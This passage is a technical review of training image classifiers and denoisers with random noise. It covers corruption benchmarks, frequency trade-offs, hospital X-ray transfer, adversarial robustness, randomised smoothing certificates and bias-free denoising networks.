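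Training with noise can improve accuracy on other corruptions even without clean images in the batch or a pretrained network. Ford and colleagues trained Inception-v3, another image classifier, from scratch and added noise to every image, with σ drawn evenly between 0 and 0.4. Its average accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise rose from 39.4% to 43.4%. When Rusak and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own method on the same type of network at σ = 0.4, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 42.0% to 46.9%. Pretraining may still help somewhat, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 120 passes through the data.

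The two methods differed far more on the noise corruptions themselves, where the gains were 3.7 and 19.7 points. The main reason appears to be that the published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and compression alters the noise in a way people can hardly see. The noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues was 57% accurate on the strongest Gaussian noise when they added it directly to the images, but only 10% accurate on the published files. For this network, compressed Gaussian noise was in effect a new kind of noise. The network of Rusak and colleagues did well on the same files, possibly because of the clean images or the pretraining, but no experiment has separated their effects.

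The number of classes is an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, training with Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 raised accuracy on impulse noise from 53.3% to 81.5%.

The choice of test probably matters more. Geirhos and colleagues reported results at one intermediate strength of each distortion. On both kinds of noise, every network that had not trained on the kind being tested scored close to chance, including the one trained on ordinary images, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. Rusak and colleagues averaged over five severities, including mild ones, and their network trained on ordinary images had 24 to 29% accuracy on noise.

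The kind of training noise may matter too. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged, so a network can learn to ignore black and white pixels and rely on the others. That strategy fails against uniform noise, which alters every pixel. A network can't learn it from Gaussian noise. Clipping also makes strong Gaussian noise resemble salt-and-pepper noise. At σ = 0.5, about a third of mid-grey values become fully black or white. This resemblance can't fully explain why Gaussian training helps with impulse noise, because the CIFAR-10 experiment used σ = 0.1, at which almost no mid-grey values become black or white.

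### Matching the noise or exceeding it

The best noise level for ResNet-50 was about 0.5, above the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark (0.38). Rusak and colleagues found a similar optimum on a corrupted version of MNIST, where accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.4%.

The network with varying σ_train is a case of matched training, since it trained on exactly the noise levels in the Gaussian test images. It did better on Gaussian noise than the network trained at 0.5, which is above the test level, by 67% to 58%. But the network trained at 0.5 did better on the corruptions other than noise, which neither network had seen in training, by 47.1% to 45.2%.

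Rusak and colleagues concluded that drawing σ from several values is unnecessary and even harmful for the other corruptions. The comparison in the table doesn't fully support this. The five levels average only 0.20, so the network trained with varying noise may have done worse because its noise was weaker, not because it varied.

### The shape of the noise

Gaussian and uniform noise can affect an image classifier in almost the same way. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, the median length of noise that made an ordinary ResNet-50 fail was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. After training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, the lengths were 74.8 and 74.9, so the added robustness carried over fully to uniform noise. A likely reason is that a network's filters add up many pixels, and the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each value.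 Similarly, Jacobson and colleagues found that Gaussian and Laplace training noise worked about equally well for noisy weights.

Noise with other distributions is much more harmful. Rusak and colleagues built a noise generator, a small network that converts random numbers for each pixel into noise. It processes every pixel separately and in the same way, so it can change the distribution of the noise values but can't create patterns across the image. They trained it to cause as many errors as possible with noise of a fixed length. The median length needed to make the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify an image was only about 16. Training the ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise raised this to about 32, still less than half the length of Gaussian noise needed against the same network.

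They then alternated between training the classifier and training the generator. Half of each batch stayed clean, 30% received noise from the current generator, and 20% received noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier would stay robust to it. At regular intervals they replaced the generator with a new one, trained from scratch against the current classifier. The noise had length 135, the same as clipped Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5.

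This made the classifier far more robust to noise, raising the median length to about 95 for the generator's noise and 137 for Gaussian noise. Most of the extra robustness did not carry over to blur, weather or digital distortions, where accuracy rose only from 47.1% with plain Gaussian training to 47.7%. Training without the earlier versions of the generator reduced that accuracy to 46.5%.

A second generator could produce noise correlated across blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, which looks a little like snow. Training with this noise helped mainly with snow. Accuracy on snow rose to 39%, compared with 35% after Gaussian training, but the average over the corruptions other than noise was 47.0%, no better than before.

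The best noise shape also depends on the kind of change the network has to withstand. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, studied classifiers that label many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. When they measured size as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, uniform noise gave the strongest guarantees. On ImageNet, uniform noise let them guarantee correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size 1, compared with 40% in earlier work with Laplace noise. When they measured size as Euclidean length, no other shape they tried beat Gaussian noise. They trained and ran each classifier with the same kind of noise, so the guarantees don't measure transfer from one shape to another.

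### Why fog and low contrast are different

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low spatial frequencies are broad changes from light to dark, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high spatial frequencies are fine detail. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed that noise training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail. If so, it should also help with blur, which removes fine detail, but not with fog or low contrast, which mostly change the low frequencies.

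To test this, they added a single wave of fixed strength to every test image and measured the errors at each wave frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The network trained with noise did much better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest.

They also trained networks with a filter in front that removed either fine detail or broad variation from every image. The table gives a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions, averaged over severities. The researchers applied the corruptions directly, without JPEG compression, and varied σ_train between 0 and 0.4.

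| | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Fine detail removed | Broad variation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Low contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

Filtering out fine detail raised and lowered accuracy on the same corruptions as noise training did, and filtering out broad variation had the opposite effect on each. This is good evidence that frequency explains much of the trade-off. But noise training does more than filter out fine detail. It raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 25 points, while the fine-detail filter raised it by 4. On JPEG compression, noise training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 70.0%, while the filter lowered it to 56.9%.

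The harm grows with the level of training noise and the severity of the corruption. On CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast, Ford and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 92.2% after training without noise, 58.9% with σ_train up to 0.1 and 41.5% with σ_train up to 0.4. At the lowest contrast, training with even the weaker noise cut accuracy from 85.7% to 19.4%.

These losses seem to conflict with the results of Rusak and colleagues, whose network lost only two points on fog and none on low contrast. JPEG compression probably explains most of this difference too. When Ford and colleagues applied fog directly to ImageNet images, noise training lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0%. On the published JPEG files, the ordinary and noise-trained networks scored 52.4% and 52.3%. Compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by almost eight points and the noise-trained network's by less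 than two, presumably because the ordinary network relied more on the fine detail that compression damages. Noise training therefore looks harmless in fog on the published benchmark, but it could noticeably reduce accuracy in fog when a camera feeds uncompressed images to the network.

Training on low-frequency noise can reduce accuracy on fog, so frequency isn't the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but needs low frequencies, which carry most of the image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes at low frequencies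 destroy the normal statistics of a natural image.

Another possible reason is that fog and low contrast make the whole image fainter, whereas noise leaves the image at full strength and adds variations to it. Noise training rewards a network for treating faint variations as noise, but in a low-contrast image the object itself is a faint variation. This would explain why stronger training noise does more harm, why the harm is greatest at the lowest contrast, and why training on random noise with the frequencies of fog doesn't prepare a network for fog.

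### Training on a wider mix

If each kind of training favours certain frequencies, training on a mixture might avoid the worst losses. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations that other researchers had chosen for accuracy on clean images. They left out the brightness and contrast changes, which are also among the benchmark's corruptions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy was 77.3% with ordinary training, 82.9% with Gaussian noise and 86.1% with AutoAugment. AutoAugment did worse than ordinary training on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation.

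The two methods differ much more in mean corruption error. With the ordinary network as the baseline at 100, Gaussian training scored 98 and AutoAugment 64. Gaussian training more than doubled the errors on fog and low contrast. The ordinary network made few errors on those corruptions, so doubling them lowers average accuracy only slightly but greatly raises a score based on ratios.

Training on other mixtures also gave broader robustness. On the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, Rusak and colleagues measured 50.4% accuracy for AugMix, which combines chains of varied image transformations, compared with 47.1% for their Gaussian training. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding waves of many frequencies to such a mixture made a CIFAR-10 classifier much less sensitive to perturbations across the whole frequency range.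 Adding noise to a good mixture can still help. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, adding Gaussian noise to AugMix lowered the average error on corrupted images from 62.4% to 60.8%. Noise also remains a problem for newer models such as CLIP. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian and shot noise were the only corruptions, out of 19, that consistently reduced accuracy across several versions of CLIP.

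Training on a wide mixture of corruptions can even improve accuracy on a corruption left out of the mixture. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the available corruptions except one and tested them on the missing one. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 82.3% to 90.2% on low contrast. Geirhos and colleagues had used much the same design and found almost no transfer. But Yin and colleagues' training mixture still included noise closely related to impulse noise, such as shot and speckle noise, and the test corruption was mild enough that an ordinarily trained network classified more than half the images correctly.

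Leaving out a single corruption is therefore a weak test if similar ones remain in the training data. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses a stricter test by excluding every type of noise in the test sets from its training mixture. It also adds a second benchmark with corruptions that differ more from the usual ones.

Even a network that copes well with noise may make different errors from people. Geirhos and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-152 called almost every very noisy image a bottle. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed the errors from that experiment, looking for one-way confusions, as when a system mistakes cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. Overall, the errors of networks trained on one distortion or on a mixture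 of noises were about as lopsided as people's. But people had one-way confusions in 71% of class pairs, and these networks in only 50 to 58%. Accuracy may explain part of this gap, because these networks made fewer errors than people, and a pair of classes that a network never confuses can't be lopsided.

### Images from other hospitals

Outside benchmarks, training and test data rarely differ by just one corruption. In *Noise Injection: Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Limited Size Datasets*, Mai and Hall (2025) studied chest X-rays, which vary between hospitals because of different scanners, procedures and file processing. They trained a model to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia using only 509 images, all from one medical network in Spain. They then tested it on 97 more images from the same sources and 849 from Germany and the United States.

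They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final classification stage. In one version, each training image received randomly chosen noise: Gaussian with σ = 0.1, speckle, Poisson (a form of shot noise) or salt-and-pepper on 5% of pixels. They added no noise to the test images, so any benefit had to carry over from artificial noise to real differences between hospitals.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random pneumonia case a higher pneumonia score than a random COVID-19 case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives averages over 31 training runs. Specificity here is the share of COVID-19 cases that the network identified correctly.

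| | Same hospitals | Other hospitals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no noise | 0.886 | 0.827 | 0.060 |
| AUROC, noise | 0.858 | 0.879 | 0.021 |
| Specificity, no noise | 0.778 | 0.825 | 0.046 |
| Specificity, noise | 0.725 | 0.837 | 0.112 |

Noise training improved AUROC at the other hospitals by 0.052 and raised accuracy there from 71% to 79%, which are real gains for a network that will be used there. The performance gap between the original and other hospitals is a poor measure of these gains because it doesn't show which hospitals had better results, and it can shrink simply because the network gets worse at the hospitals it trained on. The AUROC gap that remained after noise training was 0.021, with the other hospitals higher. The specificity gap more than doubled because specificity fell at the original hospitals, even though it improved slightly at the others.

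The benefit also depended on where the training images came from. Mai and Hall repeated the experiment three times with COVID-19 images from one country and pneumonia images from another. A network can then score well in training by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, for example from traces left by the scanner or image processing. Noise still raised AUROC at unseen hospitals by 0.03 to 0.05, but only to between 0.71 and 0.77. When the COVID-19 images came from Germany and the pneumonia images from the United States, the network identified 12% of COVID-19 cases at other hospitals, with or without noise.

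## Does training on random noise protect against worst-case perturbations?

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation to fool a particular network, and the perturbation can be too small for people to notice. Training with random noise gives some protection, but much less than training on the attacks themselves. Noise is a more useful defence when the network also classifies many noisy copies of each input and the final answer is a majority vote over its predictions, because the vote comes with a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

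### Why random noise seldom reaches the nearest boundary

An attacker looks for the shortest step from an image to the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. If the boundary is flat, the shortest step is perpendicular to it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to an image with d values, has a length of about σ√d, but its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of only σ. On a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.1, noise of length 38.8 typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. The rest of the noise is parallel to the boundary and doesn't change the image's distance from it.

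Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how far an image has to move along a random line before the classifier's answer changes. For a linear classifier, this distance is √d times D, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of input values and D is the shortest distance in any direction that changes the answer. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388. They proved a similar result for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly, and their measurements on trained networks agreed with it.

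The results of Rusak and colleagues allow a rough check. Attacks of length 0.12 cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 41.1%, so for more than half the images the nearest error was less than 0.12 away. The median length of Gaussian noise that caused an error was 39.0, at least 325 times the median distance to the nearest error.

But an attacker doesn't need full control over the direction. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions, and found that the perturbation then needs a length of about √(d/m) times D. If m is 1% of d, that is only ten times D.

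### From error rate to distance

The error rate under noise gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, noise causes an error when its component towards the boundary exceeds D. This happens with probability

μ = Φ(−D/σ), so D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1 falls below t.

For example, suppose that a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the clean image. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise does. The noise is about 24 times as long as this distance on a 32 × 32 colour image and 167 times as long on a 224 × 224 one. A classifier can therefore be 99% accurate under heavy noise and still have an error very close to the clean image.

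Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change within a size limit. Most distances were close to those the formula gives for a flat boundary. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, an attack on the same image found an error at only 0.024, so the error rate for one class can be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

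A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors can therefore be far from most noisy copies only if the error rate is close to zero, which noise training doesn't achieve. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

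The main alternative is adversarial training, which trains the network to correctly classify images with adversarial perturbations computed throughout training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, both methods increased the noise level that the network tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. Gaussian training had a larger effect on noise tolerance, while adversarial training had a larger effect on the distance. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, since it resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but was no better in noise.

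### Noise training as the only defence

Rusak and colleagues attacked four ResNet-50 networks in two ways. One attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.12, and the other limited the change in each pixel value to 0.001. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean images | Length up to 0.12 | Each value up to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
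| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Noise from a trained generator | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Gaussian training improved accuracy under attack by 8 to 10 points without reducing accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training protected the network far better but lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points. The attacks were very weak. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas Ford and colleagues illustrate attacks with a limit of eight steps.

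Training on the generator's noise instead of Gaussian noise nearly doubled the length of the Gaussian noise vectors that the network withstood, but hardly changed its accuracy under attack. If the decision boundaries had stayed flat, their distance from the inputs should have grown in proportion. Greater tolerance of random noise therefore does not reliably indicate greater tolerance of attacks.

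Noise training can do much better on a simpler problem than ImageNet. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Adversarial errors still existed almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacks to realistic images removed 90% of these errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors mostly lay near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images hard to classify. Scarce data may therefore explain part of the weaker result on ImageNet, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

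Protection against attacks doesn't necessarily help with common corruptions either. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one, with the largest drops on fog and low contrast. The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images could account for much of this loss. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy almost as much as Gaussian training did, and raised it more on every kind of blur. Adversarial training also did badly there on severe fog and low contrast. These experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and their accuracy figures describe the networks and attacks of that time.

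### Turning noise into a guarantee

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, because a stronger one may succeed. Randomised smoothing, the voting method for which Yang and colleagues compared noise shapes, can prove that an answer is safe from attacks up to a certain size. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a provable defence. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest attack size that it can guarantee safety against from the class probabilities alone.

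The method turns an existing network into a smoothed classifier, whose answer is the class that the network gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues first run 100 noisy copies through the network and note the most common class. They then run another 100,000 copies and count how often that class comes up. From this count they calculate p, a lower bound on the class's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

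R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Otherwise the procedure abstains. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. With p = 0.9 it is only 0.64.

This is the earlier distance formula with an error rate of 1 − p, but it now holds for any network. The proof uses the fact that, among all networks that give the top class with probability p around the image, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. For every other network with the same p, a move of the same length leaves the probability at least as high.

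For a linear classifier, the certified radius R is exactly the distance to the boundary. For other networks, R can be much smaller than that distance. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example in which no perturbation of any size could change the answer, yet R could be made arbitrarily close to zero.

A certified radius is much smaller than the noise used to produce it. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, while the certified radius in the example is 1.16. An attack of length 1 could change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 of that range each.

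The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, p is only about 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. These predictions were right for 65% of images, and the method abstained on 12%.

### More noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

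Doubling σ doubles the radius if p stays the same, but p usually falls because the images become harder to recognise. For example, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give a radius of 0.58. At σ = 0.5, the radius exceeds 0.58 only if p is above 0.88.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. Cohen and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 with four noise levels, each time training the network at the level used for smoothing:

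| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the limit of 3.8σ. Protection against larger attacks therefore requires a larger σ, which causes more errors on clean images (the radius-0 column). On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy on clean images and 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.00, clean accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images had a correct answer certified to a radius of 3.

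Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 2 × 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the height and width can have twice the σ without becoming harder to classify. The certified radius then doubles, but the Euclidean length of the image also doubles, so the protection is no stronger relative to that length.

### Which noise level should the network train with?

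In randomised smoothing, the user adds the test noise and so knows its form and its strength, σ_test, which is the smoothing level. The case for matched training should therefore be strong here.

Training without noise fails badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations whose absolute changes add up to at most 0.5.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that, with uniform smoothing noise, a network trained without noise scores 10.2%, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing, while one trained with noise scores 69.8%. Cohen and colleagues explain that in high dimensions noisy images hardly overlap with clean ones, so a network trained only on clean images has never seen anything like the noisy inputs it has to classify.

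They also fixed the smoothing noise at σ = 0.50 and trained with different noise levels. Certified accuracy was lower at every other training level they tried than at 0.50. Training below 0.50 seemed to be worse than training above it, as in the one-weight example when the mismatch was large. This is good evidence for matching the training noise to the smoothing noise, but only at one smoothing level.

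Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, reached a different conclusion about clean accuracy. They found that in two-class problems where training always finds the best possible classifier, whether noise training helps depends on what they call the interference distance, roughly the average distance between separate regions of the same class.

A small example of the kind they use shows how this works. Inputs are spread evenly along a line. Those from −1 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 1 belong to class A, and the rest, including those in the gap between, belong to class B. The smoothing noise is uniform over a window 3.6 wide. Class A has a total length of 1.6, so it fills at most 44% of any window, and the vote is B everywhere. If the network is trained with uniform noise over a window 1 wide, 60% of that window belongs to class A in the middle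 of the gap, so the network learns to predict A everywhere from −1 to 1. This longer stretch fills more than half of the smoothing window around every point inside it, so the vote there is A. The smoothed classifier is then wrong only in the 0.4-wide gap, instead of on all of class A.

Matched training would fail in this example, because with a training window 3.6 wide, the network would learn to answer B everywhere. Noise training also stops helping if the gap is too wide. A training window 1 wide can't bridge a gap of 1.2, so the vote is again B everywhere.

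Training with noise does harm when the regions of a class are round and far apart. More than half of the space around a point on a ball's surface lies outside the ball, so noise training shrinks the region where the network answers correctly. Voting then shrinks it again. Pal and Sulam proved that for such problems the smoothed classifier makes the fewest errors if the network trains without noise.

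The weakness of this theory is that it assumes a network trained on clean data gives the right answer for every input, including noisy inputs unlike any in its training set. Real networks don't, which is probably the main reason they need noise training. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with some noise helped at every smoothing level Pal and Sulam tested, but the best noise level for training was not necessarily the same as the smoothing level.

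The two studies probably differ because they measured different things. Pal and Sulam counted errors on clean images, where the correct class only needs the most votes across the noisy copies. A large certified radius requires the network to classify nearly every noisy copy correctly, which is much closer to what matched training optimises. Qin and Vucinic's experiments with noisy activations fit this explanation, because voting also moved the best training noise level away from the test level there.

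Training on a range of noise levels avoids having to choose one. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with the noise level σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under attack, this one classifier could replace separate classifiers trained at fixed levels of 0.37 and above. They also used a second network to choose the smoothing level for each image, which improved accuracy under attack. However, an attacker can target the second network too, and certified accuracy fell when the guarantee had to cover large attacks on that network.

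Noise training may provide much of the practical protection even without the smoothing vote, though it provides no certificate on its own. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) attacked noise-trained networks with and without smoothing on four image datasets. Accuracy under attack was similar, especially at low noise levels. However, they used a different attack for each version, and each attack took only 20 steps, so a stronger one might have revealed a larger difference.

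### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since extended randomised smoothing beyond images with added noise. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for rotations, poisoned training data and groups of reinforcement learning agents. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image still takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs on noisy copies, and even a small chance of a false certificate is too much where security is critical. It instead builds networks whose output provably can't change quickly, which gives certainty without sampling, and scales them to billions of parameters. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* keeps the noise but replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, which makes certification almost ten times faster.

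Certified accuracy can be much lower than accuracy under actual attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing with σ = 0.25 to a language model that detects attacks on computer networks. On one dataset, robustness under attack was up to 30 points higher than certified accuracy. Part of this gap arises because the attack test counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The attacks were also designed against a different model, which usually makes them weaker.

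A certificate covers only the kind and size of perturbation in its theorem, so the guarantee does not apply if an attacker makes a larger or different kind of change. *Position* (2025) states in its full title that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

Smoothing no longer requires the classifier to handle all the noise itself, because a diffusion model can remove the noise from each copy before classification. The certificate then depends on how well the denoiser works at the chosen σ. *LipNeXt* credits diffusion models with further improvements on ImageNet.

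## Can a network built to remove noise handle levels it never saw?

A denoiser is a network that takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. To train it, researchers add noise to clean images and minimise the squared difference between the network's output and the original. Because its task is to remove noise, a denoiser can fail badly when the noise is stronger than any it trained on. Simple changes to the network's design prevent most of this failure.

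A blind denoiser receives the noisy image but not the noise level. While a classifier can do well after training at a single level, a blind denoiser usually trains on a range, such as σ from 0 to 55. Denoising papers report σ on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, where σ = 25 is about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale.

The standard score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE),

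where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel value. Higher is better. A gain of 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error, and a gain of 3 dB means about half. An unprocessed noisy image has an MSE of σ², which gives 34.2 dB at σ = 5, 14.2 dB at σ = 50 and 2.1 dB at σ = 200. A denoiser that scores below these values has made the image worse.

### Why ordinary denoisers fail outside their range

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced the failure to the constants that a network adds in its layers, known as biases. For a given noisy image y, the output of a ReLU network is

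f(y) = Ay + b.

The matrix A computes a weighted sum of the input pixels for each output pixel, and b is the total contribution of the biases to the output. Both depend on which ReLUs are active, so they change with the image and the noise.

The researchers trained DnCNN, a widely used denoiser with 20 convolutional layers, on noise levels from 0 to 100, 0 to 55 or 0 to 30. Within the training range, b was small and the weighted sums made up most of the output. Above it, b grew sharply and the network removed much less noise than the image contained. Three other network designs behaved the same way.

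Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang (2021) point out in *CDLNet* that a bias followed by a ReLU acts as a threshold. This suggests how a fixed bias can do harm. Suppose the noise values reaching a unit have a standard deviation of 10, and training has set the threshold at 30. Only about 0.1% of the values get through. If the noise becomes five times stronger, the threshold stays at 30 and 27% get through.

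Mohan and colleagues removed every additive constant from the networks, including those in batch normalisation, and changed nothing else. The bias-free networks did about as well as the originals at noise levels inside the training range and far better outside it, in some cases at more than ten times the strongest training noise. This is good evidence that the constants caused the originals' failure outside that range.

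### Treating strong noise as weak noise on a fainter image

Without constants, a ReLU network satisfies

f(αy) = αf(y) for any α above 0.

Multiplying a layer's input by α multiplies its weighted sums by α, and a ReLU preserves the factor because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). The same holds for every layer in turn.

For example, suppose a bias-free denoiser trained on noise up to σ = 50 receives an image x with noise n at σ = 100. Halving the noisy image gives x/2 + n/2, which is a fainter image with noise at σ = 50. By the scaling property,

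f(x + n) = 2f(x/2 + n/2).

The output for the unfamiliar noise level is therefore exactly twice the output for a half-contrast image at a familiar noise level. An ordinary network's outputs at the two levels are not linked in this way.

Scaling doesn't change the contrast of the image relative to the noise. If the light and dark rows of a brick wall differ by 40 grey levels, the difference is 0.4 times the noise at σ = 100. Halving reduces the difference to 20 grey levels and the noise to 50, so the ratio is still 0.4. In training at σ = 50, the same wall would have had a ratio of 0.8. The network now has to recover a fainter wall, and some of the detail may be impossible for any denoiser to recover. The method can still work because "a rescaled image is still an image", as Mohan and colleagues put it, and ordinary photographs contain plenty of faint detail, for instance in shadows and haze.

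The scaling property alone doesn't enable a denoiser to handle noise levels it never saw. The single-number denoiser from the discussion of matched training has this property exactly if it always multiplies its input by 0.8, but 0.8 is right for only one noise level. An image denoiser can do better because it receives many pixels, and their pattern shows how strong the noise is relative to the image.

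The bias-free networks adapted in this way. As the noise increased, they averaged each pixel over a wider area but avoided averaging across edges. In effect, they kept a limited set of image patterns and discarded the rest, and the number they kept fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ. Each pattern lets through noise with a variance of σ², so the total squared error grows roughly as σ² × 1/σ = σ. Doubling σ therefore raises the error by about 3 dB, compared with 6 dB if the network always kept the same patterns. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain why the networks generalise so well.

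Bias-free networks trained on Gaussian noise also worked on uniform noise. When the task was to remove both blur and noise, they handled new noise levels as long as the blur stayed the same. They did no better than ordinary networks on new amounts of blur, as expected, because dimming an image doesn't reduce its blur.

### Newer bias-free networks

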